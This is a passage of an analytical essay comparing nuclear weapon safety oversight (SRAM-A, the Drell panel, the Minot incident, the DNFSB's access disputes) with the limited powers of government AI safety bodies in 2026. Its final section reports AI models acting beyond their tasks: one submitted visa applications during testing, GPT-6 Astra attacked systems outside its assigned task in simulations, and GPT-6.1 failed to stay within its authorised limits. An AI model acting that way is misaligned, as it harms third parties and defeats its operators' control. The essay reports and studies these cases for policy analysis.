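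The Roanoke Times (1990), which carried the Washington Post's report, called the testimony impromptu and said it seemed to surprise both departments. Senator James Exon, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, said any reasonable person would conclude that the deployment had to change.

Smith had broken the story in the Post on 23 May, reporting the Defense Department's decision to keep the missile on alert and the quarrel between the departments. Stevens lists a leak to the press among the reasons for the eventual outcome but does not say who leaked it.

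Barker could influence what the council discussed, but he could not stop senators from questioning the directors. The directors could have avoided the question by pointing to the unfinished study. Stevens thinks it "nonsensical" to credit them with resolving the issue, and he reports that Narath later claimed to have been "blindsided". But Stevens had retired five years earlier, and his account of these weeks dates the Post's story two days late and wrongly names Nuckolls's predecessor as the director of Livermore. Even if the directors were unprepared for the question, their answers may have made a difference.

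### Cheney's orders and the Drell panel

In early June Cheney ordered the SRAM-A off alert bombers until the special study was complete. The order required no new parts, and he could have given it at any time since taking office the previous year. Publicity most likely explains the timing, because the study had not yet produced a result.

The study concluded in July that safety was inadequate. Barker had demanded this analysis, and it supported the minority opinion he had not accepted as sufficient. In December Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

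Moe's persistence may have hurt his career. Pacific-Sierra did much of its business with the military, and Stevens writes that Moe's campaign apparently displeased people there. Moe left the firm for a time and studied artificial intelligence at Boston University. Peurifoy recorded receiving a negative performance rating in 1989, although nobody has shown that the Glenn briefing was the reason.

The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, had meanwhile asked three physicists to review the safety of the stockpile. Sidney Drell chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, who had helped to promote coded locks almost thirty years earlier. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from their report, states that the government had taken "immediate steps", including the temporary removal of the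 SRAM-A. These steps came more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter.

The House Armed Services Committee's panel was more critical elsewhere in the full report, where it expressed concern that serious issues "known for at least a decade remained unattended for so many years". The panel presented its findings on 18 December, after Cheney had made the ban permanent, so the report did not cause his decision. But it was a public explanation of the problem by scientists whom the Pentagon could not easily dismiss.

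The panel's main proposals were about who could challenge a weapon's safety and who had to listen:

- "Red teams" from both departments would try to find faults in every weapon and its procedures, and could take unresolved disputes to the two secretaries.
- An advisory committee would examine safety practices and report directly to the secretaries.
- The Department of Energy's representative would chair the Nuclear Weapons Council on safety matters, to offset the Defense Department's majority.
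- The secretaries would issue a joint policy and a strategy for dealing with the older weapons in good time.

These measures would have made it harder for officials such as Wade and Barker to keep a dispute from the secretaries, but would not have required a secretary to act on it.

### The reforms and their decline

In October 1990, before the panel reported, the Senate confirmed Richard Claytor as head of the Department of Energy's weapons programme. This gave the department the permanent representative of the intended rank that it had lacked on the council. In 1991, after the report, Cheney and Watkins signed a joint policy statement. They called safety, security, control and effectiveness all "of paramount importance", but did not specify what to do when effectiveness conflicted with safety. They also left out the strategy for older weapons that the panel had requested.

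The weapon safety committee, which was supposed to bring safety problems to the council, lasted about five years. Its members included senior officers from each service, but departments began to send more junior people. Many of the officials who did the daily work thought the two secretaries had imposed the committee on them, and they had less reason to give it their time once the SRAM-A was off alert.

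In early 1994 the council considered merging the safety committee with its standing committee to save effort, although the safety committee met for only two hours a month. Richard Hahn, one of the Department of Energy's original members, objected in writing that the merger would badly weaken the safety function. The merger went ahead in mid-1994. Stevens expected safety to get less attention whenever the same people also had to deal with apparently urgent problems elsewhere in the weapons programme.

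Sandia reorganised its safety work in late 1991, a few months after Peurifoy retired. Narath created a Surety Assessment Center with Richard Schwoebel as director. Schwoebel, a materials scientist, had led Sandia's investigation of the 1989 gun explosion on the battleship *Iowa*, but he had no background in weapon development or nuclear safety. Jim Ney, who had succeeded Stevens as head of the nuclear safety department, had to accept a demotion to stay in the field.

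The centre brought safety work together under a director, but some 16 departments reported to that one person. Sandia also replaced the executive vice president who represented it on the weapon safety committee with Schwoebel, who was two levels below. Stevens thought the laboratory had given up experience in safety policy. The reorganisation broke up the arrangement he had built, so he was not neutral, but his complaint fits his long-held view that technical knowledge matters more than a safety office's place in the organisation.

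The committee's other weakness was that the standards hardly changed. Richard Brodie, who had drawn up the retrofit schedule in 1977, pointed out that safety groups had passed weapon systems that officials later judged unacceptable. He proposed new standards that considered both how well a system prevented accidents and how well it limited their effects. Sandia and the Department of Energy's headquarters supported him. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's field offices wanted a different version, and one field official warned that Brodie's would "shut down" the weapons complex. By 1993 the two sides had stopped making progress, and the Defense Department's standards remained essentially those of 1960.

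### Persistence, chance and the end of the Cold War

Stevens attributes the result on the SRAM-A to the leak, personal commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system really worked, and luck. Persistence was necessary. Peurifoy had spent years preparing the case, so he had a photograph, a record of past briefings and a critical review ready when Glenn arrived. But he had been using much of the same evidence since the 1970s without getting the missile taken off alert.

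Luck played a part in both cases. Agnew happened to hear about Sandia's coded switch before he went to Europe, and Glenn happened to be about to travel with Watkins. Agnew could do more after his visit because he was advising a committee that was responsible for nuclear weapons, already worried about custody and in contact with a new President. Glenn had no such committee behind him. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee had heard Sandia's case in January 1988, and senators heard Roger Batzel's warning about the Grand Forks fire the same year. Both briefings came before Glenn's visit, but no committee took responsibility for following them up, and neither led to the missile's removal.

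The end of the Cold War made Cheney's decision much easier because the Soviet threat was receding. Moe thought the services had resisted more strongly in earlier years because more old weapons were in use and changing them would have cost more. A paper from the 1990s on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, concludes that weapon retirements had helped resolve most of the Drell panel's concerns.

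Kennedy's order to install coded locks shows that civilians could overrule the services even at the height of the Cold War. But that order came with dedicated funding, and a locked weapon could stay on alert in Europe. The Air Force had no modified SRAM-A to put on its bombers, so banning the existing missile meant giving up some readiness. A Secretary of Defense considering a ban in 1980 would have faced a harder choice than Cheney did.

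Cheney's June 1990 ban also came late, and it kept the SRAM-A off alert for only about fifteen extra months. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced in a televised address that all strategic bombers would come off alert, which would have removed the missile anyway. In the same address he cancelled the SRAM II, the replacement that officials had given as the reason to wait.

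## Oversight from outside the weapons programme

Sandia's engineers got the SRAM-A off alert only after a senator and a newspaper took up their case. Scholars disagree about whether organisations that handle nuclear weapons can correct their own faults without outside pressure. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that self-interest, secrecy and fear of blame often keep them from learning. He disputed the theory that training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make dangerous work very safe.

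### Can a dangerous organisation learn from its mistakes?

The more hopeful theory came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. In the 1980s they studied organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, that did hazardous work with few serious accidents. They found that people in these "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly and checked each other's work. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations if they saw something dangerous.

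Redundancy is central to the theory. Two inspectors should miss far fewer faults than one, but only if they fail independently. The same condition applies to the two strong links in a warhead.

Sagan built on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who thought that some accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems where one failure quickly leads to another. Sagan added that people in an organisation have careers and budgets to protect, so they may hide mistakes or explain them away. He tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces, which should have supported the optimistic theory because they had never caused an accidental war. He found a series of near misses that the forces' good record had obscured.

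One of his cases was the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. It was flying there partly to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which could have looked like an attack. The backup the Air Force had added therefore also created a new way to get a false alarm.

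La Porte objected that his group had described how some unusually reliable organisations worked and had never claimed that such organisations could guarantee safety. A defender of the theory can also argue that the near misses ended harmlessly because other layers of protection held. Sagan answers that luck would have produced the same record, and the accident record contains too few cases to show which explanation is right.

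Sandia's history gives each side some support. The laboratory recalled the W72 within months of finding a fault in it, as a high-reliability theorist would hope. But Peurifoy designed weapons for years without seeing most of the accident reports, which fits Sagan's account of secrecy almost exactly. How hard it is to act on a lesson probably matters too, since recalling a few undeployed warheads was much easier than taking the SRAM-A off alert.

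If Sagan is right, a reviewer needs to come from outside the organisation and get information without its permission, since its managers have reasons to withhold the worst of it. Outsiders have a smaller role in high-reliability theory, which holds that most safety comes from daily habits that an inspector cannot supply. An inspector who punishes people for admitting mistakes may make them report fewer. But even under this theory, somebody has to notice when good habits fade, and the people who have lost them are badly placed to do so.

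### Six missiles from Minot

In 2007 the Air Force accidentally flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles were supposed to carry no nuclear warheads. Several groups should have checked them when they left storage, on the way to the aircraft and before takeoff, but none caught the mistake. The National Security Archive recounts that the missiles sat unguarded for hours. The warheads were outside proper nuclear security for about 36 hours, and for most of that time nobody knew they were missing.

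The warheads were W80-1s, which had both ENDS and insensitive explosive, so they would have been relatively well protected if the bomber had crashed. But neither feature could stop a crew from loading the wrong missile. Preventing that depended on procedures, and the checks were not independent in practice, perhaps because each crew relied on the others.

The Air Force had been paying less attention to nuclear weapons for years. Bombers came off alert in 1991, so their crews had much less practice with live weapons. In 1992 the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command and gave its bombers to a command mainly concerned with conventional war. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had fallen sharply since the end of the Cold War, including among senior leaders.

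In March 2008, the Pentagon disclosed a second mistake. It had sent missile nose-cone parts to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. In June, after an inquiry into that shipment, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. The following year, the Air Force put its bombers and land-based missiles under a new command devoted to nuclear forces.

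High-reliability theorists could correctly say that Minot had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation, but that does not explain how an organisation keeps up demanding habits when nothing seems to go wrong. Stevens had worried about this in 1994, when the Nuclear Weapons Council merged its safety committee into another body. In the Minot case, internal inspections had failed to maintain attention, and two public embarrassments restored it.

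### A board that can advise but not order

Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as a permanent outside reviewer for another part of the programme. The Board examines the plants and laboratories where Department of Energy contractors build, dismantle and study nuclear weapons, and the sites where they clean up the waste. It has no authority over how the Air Force handles weapons, so it could not have prevented the Minot flight.

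The law, reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), provides for a Board of five civilian experts in nuclear safety. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They may not work for the department or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. The Board can employ up to 130 full-time staff. These provisions separate the Board from the organisations it reviews much more clearly than the safety study groups were separated, since most of those groups' members came from the services.

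The Board reviews the department's safety standards, investigates dangerous events and practices, and examines the designs of new facilities before construction starts. It can station inspectors at the sites and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. It can also legally require the Secretary of Energy to report to it on a particular subject.

Congress excluded "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions, so the Board does not judge whether a warhead would survive a bomber fire. It does oversee the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, and the same law entitles it to any of the department's weapon information that it needs for this work.

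The Board can require the department to report, but cannot order it to do anything else. Under the statute, the Secretary is both "operator and regulator" of the facilities, so the official responsible for producing weapons also decides whether production is safe enough. The Board's role is to give this official independent advice. By law, nothing the Board does or fails to do in reviewing a new facility may delay or prevent its construction.

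One defence of this arrangement is that a board with the power to close a plant could interrupt the supply of weapons without having to answer for the country's defence, whereas a single secretary is accountable for both. According to *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, Congress looked at an alternative in 1997, when it told the Board to compare its work with regulation by an outside agency such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors. The department still regulates its own defence facilities.

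### What happened to Recommendation 2020-1

The Board's main tool is the formal recommendation. The Board must consider whether its proposal is technically and economically feasible and assess the risk where it has enough data. A 2013 change in the law added a draft stage to the process. The Secretary must respond publicly and can accept or reject the recommendation. If the Secretary accepts it, the department writes an implementation plan.

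Recommendation 2020-1 concerned the department's own rules. The Board had found that they did not contain enough clear requirements to ensure that sites protected workers and the public consistently. In response, the department promised a new order and revisions to its supporting standards. DNFSB (2026), in a report to Congress that January, listed three overdue documents:

| Document | Subject | Original due date |
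|---|---|---|
| Order 421.1 | the safety analysis that governs how a facility operates | 27 December 2024 |
| Standard 1104 | how officials review and approve that analysis | 27 December 2024 |
| Standard 1027 | how to classify facilities by hazard | 8 June 2025 |

Experts from industry, the department and the Board had helped to draft the order. On 8 May 2025 the department told the Board that it could not estimate when it would finish any of the three documents, because it was still working out the effects of organisational changes. It could have proposed a revised plan but had not by January 2026. In the first half of 2026 it met none of its outstanding commitments under the Board's open recommendations.

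The department had agreed that the rules needed work, and experts had drafted a solution, but the Board could not make the department issue the order. Officials likewise accepted the goal of Glenn Fowler's retrofit proposals after 1974 but kept postponing the work.

The department rejected another recommendation, 2019-2, on the Savannah River facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board was concerned that an accident such as a fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers to a large dose of radiation. In October 2023 it used its binding power to require an annual report and briefing on safety improvements. This was a sensible way to monitor the problem after the refusal, but it worked only as long as the department kept reporting, and the department missed the deadline of 4 April 2026.

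Meanwhile, on 13 August 2026 the department announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four others. The department presents the project as a move from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories worried that the changes weakened safety protections and ended standard reporting of injuries and incidents. They asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate who had proposed the changes and whether anyone had analysed the risks beforehand.

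### The access order of 2018

The quality of the Board's advice depends on the information it receives. The law requires the Secretary to give "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary for its work. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. This mattered because contractors run the sites and know the most about their daily problems.

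According to DNFSB (2026), a letter to the Energy Secretary dated 29 April, Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 by restricting the Secretary's power to refuse access to people who lacked the right security clearance or did not need the access for their duties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the order had wrongly tried to let the department decide what the Board should see.

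The department replaced the order. At Congress's direction, the two agencies also signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement a few months later. The dispute seemed to be over for a time. In its report to Congress for the first half of 2025, DNFSB (2025) said that the department had not denied it any information. The complaints that followed are therefore harder to dismiss as routine for an oversight body.

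### New restrictions in 2026

On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent new instructions to the department's site managers. One worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme. If site staff thought a request might be outside the Board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. They were also not to share draft safety standards or the department's internal deliberations.

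The officials argued that the Board was an advisory body whose staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allowed. They also wanted to protect the ability of the President and the Secretary to deliberate in private. These concerns have some merit. Officials may speak less openly if an outside agency reads every draft, and the law limits the Board to defence nuclear facilities. Under the law, the standards that the Board reviews include "all applicable" orders, which gives the department some basis for withholding drafts.

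The text of the law better supports the Board's argument. Access depends on what the Board considers necessary, which would mean little if the department could overrule the Board's judgement. The amended law also forbids the Board to publish deliberative information that the department gives it. Congress would hardly have needed that rule if the Board was never supposed to receive such information.

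The instructions also cite the ban on reviewing weapon safety but omit the next sentence of the statute, which gives the Board access to weapon information it needs. The omission matters for work such as a review at Pantex, where the Board's staff were examining the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send current into a warhead, and Stevens had seen in the 1950s how an electrical check on a training bomb could set off its detonators. The testers also confirm that some of a warhead's safety parts work.

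The testers are plant equipment, and the plant's approved safety arrangements depend on them. But they are used on weapons, so an official could also call the review an inquiry into weapon safety. The staff had asked for 33 documents from NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia. On 11 March, the day after the instructions were dated, NNSA stopped supporting the review while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. By July the Board was telling Congress that it had been unable to do the review.

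In that July report, DNFSB (2026) called its access problems "the most significant in its history" and listed eight explicit denials in six months. Some ended arrangements that had lasted for years. NNSA stopped letting the Board's staff listen to a regular safety call among NNSA sites and began removing material from reports on the Nevada test site. It also withheld the technical reviews supporting permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying they were for internal use.

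The Board's account is one side of a dispute, and the department may have reasons it has not made public. But the Board used its binding power to require a reply to its April letter by 30 May, and the Secretary did not answer by then. The Board can also issue subpoenas, but it took the matter to Congress in its July report.

Delaying the Board's access can hinder oversight as effectively as refusing it, as happened with an underground laboratory in Nevada. Scientists there study plutonium in experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA's leaders were considering exempting the laboratory from requirements on automatic fire suppression and the safety of people underground. NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss the subject, and NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the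 exemption while the staff lacked access.

The Board could still criticise the decision but had lost the chance to advise on it beforehand. The department's ban on sharing draft standards has the same effect. Sandia's engineers had learned with the B61-5 that an objection can achieve little after everyone else has agreed.

### A board with one member

The Board was also running out of members. It needs three for a quorum, the minimum for formal decisions, and it lost its quorum in October 2023, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*. Patricia Lee joined in September 2024. Joyce Connery, the former chair, retired in January 2025, leaving only two members, according to the Board's inspector general (DNFSB OIG, 2025).

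The other member, Thomas Summers, finished his second term on 18 October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Lee became acting chair and that her term runs until October 2027. She was still the only member in July 2026.

Board members could once serve until a successor took office, but in 2019 Congress required them to leave when their terms end unless the departure would cause the Board to lose its quorum. That exception would have allowed Summers to stay on a board of three, but it did not apply because the Board was down to two members and had already lost its quorum.

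In 2022, Congress added another safeguard, which lets the chair exercise the Board's powers in consultation with another member for one year after the loss of a quorum. But the chair needs another member's agreement to issue a recommendation or start an investigation. On a plain reading of the law, the Board lost both powers when Summers left, about three months before the year was up. The Spokesman-Review, citing the Government Accountability Office, reported that by January 2026 the Board would be unable to issue formal recommendations.

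Some of the department's career officials cited the missing quorum as their reason for not answering certain requests. The Board replied that the department must cooperate however many members the Board has. Exchange Monitor, another trade publication, reported that Summers had delegated some powers to senior staff before leaving, including the power to issue reporting requirements. The staff could therefore still legally require the department to answer questions, but nobody could make a formal recommendation about what they found.

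Some of the Board's difficulties were internal. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites earlier assessments that the Board's effectiveness had declined, largely because its members got on badly. The Board had since fixed most of the problems that those assessments identified. Five independent experts can quarrel, but a board of one has nobody to challenge its conclusions, and the Board will have no members if Lee leaves before a successor arrives.

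The law requires the President to nominate a replacement within 180 days of the end of a member's term or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The President can meet this requirement by sending further explanations every 90 days. An administration that finds the Board inconvenient can therefore weaken it by not nominating replacements, without asking Congress to abolish it.

The Board could not give orders, so publicity had been one of its strongest means of influence. Its inspectors' regular reports let members of Congress, journalists and people living near the sites see problems that the department might have preferred to handle quietly. In summer 2026 the Board stopped posting these reports while it worked with the department on how to review documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on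 DOE ops*. The access dispute was still in the news in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the Board's trouble getting unredacted reports and schedules of highly hazardous work in Nevada.

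## What government AI safety bodies can do in 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can at least compel the Energy Secretary to send it reports. The American and British bodies that test AI models have no such power over AI companies, and they see unreleased models only when a company agrees. The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, but companies do not need its approval to release a model.

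### A small centre in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. No statute gave the institute authority over AI companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, agreed to let it test major new models before and after release.

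The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name apparently follows an order of 29 September. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents.

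The US centre for AI safety can test a model and give its opinion, but it cannot require a company to submit a model, correct a fault or delay a release. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

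The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but while the centre publishes no research, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered its results.

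Some technical work continues. The centre and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, have produced 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. When models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases. The test's developers kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

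Agents, models that carry out many steps on a computer with little supervision, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing even an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake made along the way.

### A classified threshold at the NSA

In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, the main role in testing AI models for hacking ability. His Executive Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director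 decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", while NIST has only a consulting role.

Under Trump's AI executive order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the change because it let companies comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A review that must fit a company's launch schedule leaves little time to investigate anything unexpected. By its own terms, the order also does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

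The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it released neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner also found it unclear whether companies that follow the framework may share their models with foreign governments, a question that matters to the British institute.

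The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its errors. The federation suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

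The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for how "trusted partners", the organisations that get a powerful model early, are chosen. The federation wants NIST to publish the selection criteria, which would reveal much less than publishing the test.

The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills would fall outside it. The 1968 nuclear limits similarly left out plutonium scatter.

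### How the government took a model off the market

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this ended public access to the models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic could not reliably exclude foreign users and had to withdraw the model from everyone.

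Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon apparently prompted the decision by telling officials about a way around the model's safeguards. It says the decision was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. The Commerce Department thus used a power that its testing centre lacks, seemingly without relying on an evaluation by the centre.

The legal basis is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit. Just Security argues that compulsory approval of new models would need existing statutory authority or a new law. But a company whose product is off the market may lose customers long before a court rules.

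On 26 June OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had therefore delayed a release by at least 12 days under an officially voluntary system.

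The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation critical of the administration, concludes that the United States now in effect licenses AI models. Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article, so they are not independent. The GPT-5.6 launch is reasonable evidence for the conclusion, although OpenAI might have agreed to the request even without Anthropic's example. An ordinary licensing system would at least tell companies what standard they had to meet and how to appeal. The Center accepts that somebody in government may need to stop a release, but it objects to the President having this power alone and in secret. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

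### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and the institute has reported having more than 100 technical staff.

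It has no statutory powers. Companies give it access voluntarily, sometimes to versions with the safeguards switched off, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. It can advise the company and the government but cannot demand a test or delay a release. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The government's *Artificial intelligence update*, published a week earlier, listed no bill on frontier AI.

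Expertise partly makes up for this lack of authority, because a developer can learn from a skilled outside test. But a body that needs a developer's permission to test has to consider whether the developer will respond to a harsh report by denying it access to the next model.

The European AI Office belongs to the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Commission has given its staff as more than 125, but many of them work on matters such as research funding and innovation policy. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce them. It can now:

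- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it for this purpose;
- request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines also apply to a company that refuses access or ignores a request to withdraw a model, so the Commission can enforce these requests. But the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model only if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. In practice, the Commission is more likely to act against a model already on sale than to block one before its release.

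| Body | Access to unreleased models | Can it require a test? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | if the company agrees | no | no |
| NSA, under the June order | if the company agrees, for up to 30 days | no | no |
| US Commerce Department | through CAISSI | no | it has used export controls to remove models |
| UK AI Security Institute | if the company agrees | no | no |
| European Commission | no routine access | yes, in certain cases | no prior approval, but it can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

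### The accord, the task force and state laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

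An auditor with a large company's money and cooperation could examine far more than CAISSI can on $10 million a year. But the company can also limit what the auditor sees or stop using it. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked what role remains for government testing if companies set up or hire their own evaluators.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and that the administration does not present it as a regulator. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

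The group has until about the start of February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. It is also supposed to keep the United States ahead in the technology, which is the aim Clayton emphasises. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

Within a week, the task force had to respond to an incident. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing. The department had processed none of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, then reported that the administration was taking a more active stance. The task force said that AI companies had to disclose and fix such incidents as a matter of national security. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates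 AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they cover cases in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions without instruction. Under the practices, companies should meet their existing legal duties and voluntarily share further information about incidents and near misses. The task force's statement a week earlier could reasonably have left companies unsure whether reporting was compulsory.

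The practices also recommend outside auditors and advise companies to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This leaves the decision to the people responsible for the product.

States can make some safety measures compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. A law can require an outside check that the White House accord only asks companies to accept. However, an auditor normally examines whether a company follows its own procedures and has no power to keep a model off the market.

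### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after giving it the highest cyber risk rating in the company's own safety framework. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, called "Critical". It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated a model Critical. On 3 September it began the rollout with selected organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

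Before Astra's release, the UK institute tested it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked systems outside its assigned task in more than a quarter of runs, over four times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web reported these findings in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

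OpenAI had its own results before the release and probably knew at least some of the institute's. The company needed no government's formal consent to release Astra. The institute could not block the release, and neither could the NSA under the June order. The Commerce Department could have tried export controls again, and the European Commission could have opened an evaluation or sought restrictions in Europe. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA examined Astra or what it concluded, because the framework is unpublished and the threshold is classified.

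OpenAI's public restrictions most obviously address users who ask for help with hacking. The British result points to a different danger, which is that a model can refuse all such requests and still attack something on its own initiative while doing another job. The result does not prove that the release was a mistake, because the targets were simulated and the safeguards were off.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. OpenAI designed the model, ran the tests and judged the results unacceptable, much as Peurifoy had refused to release designs without the new safety parts.

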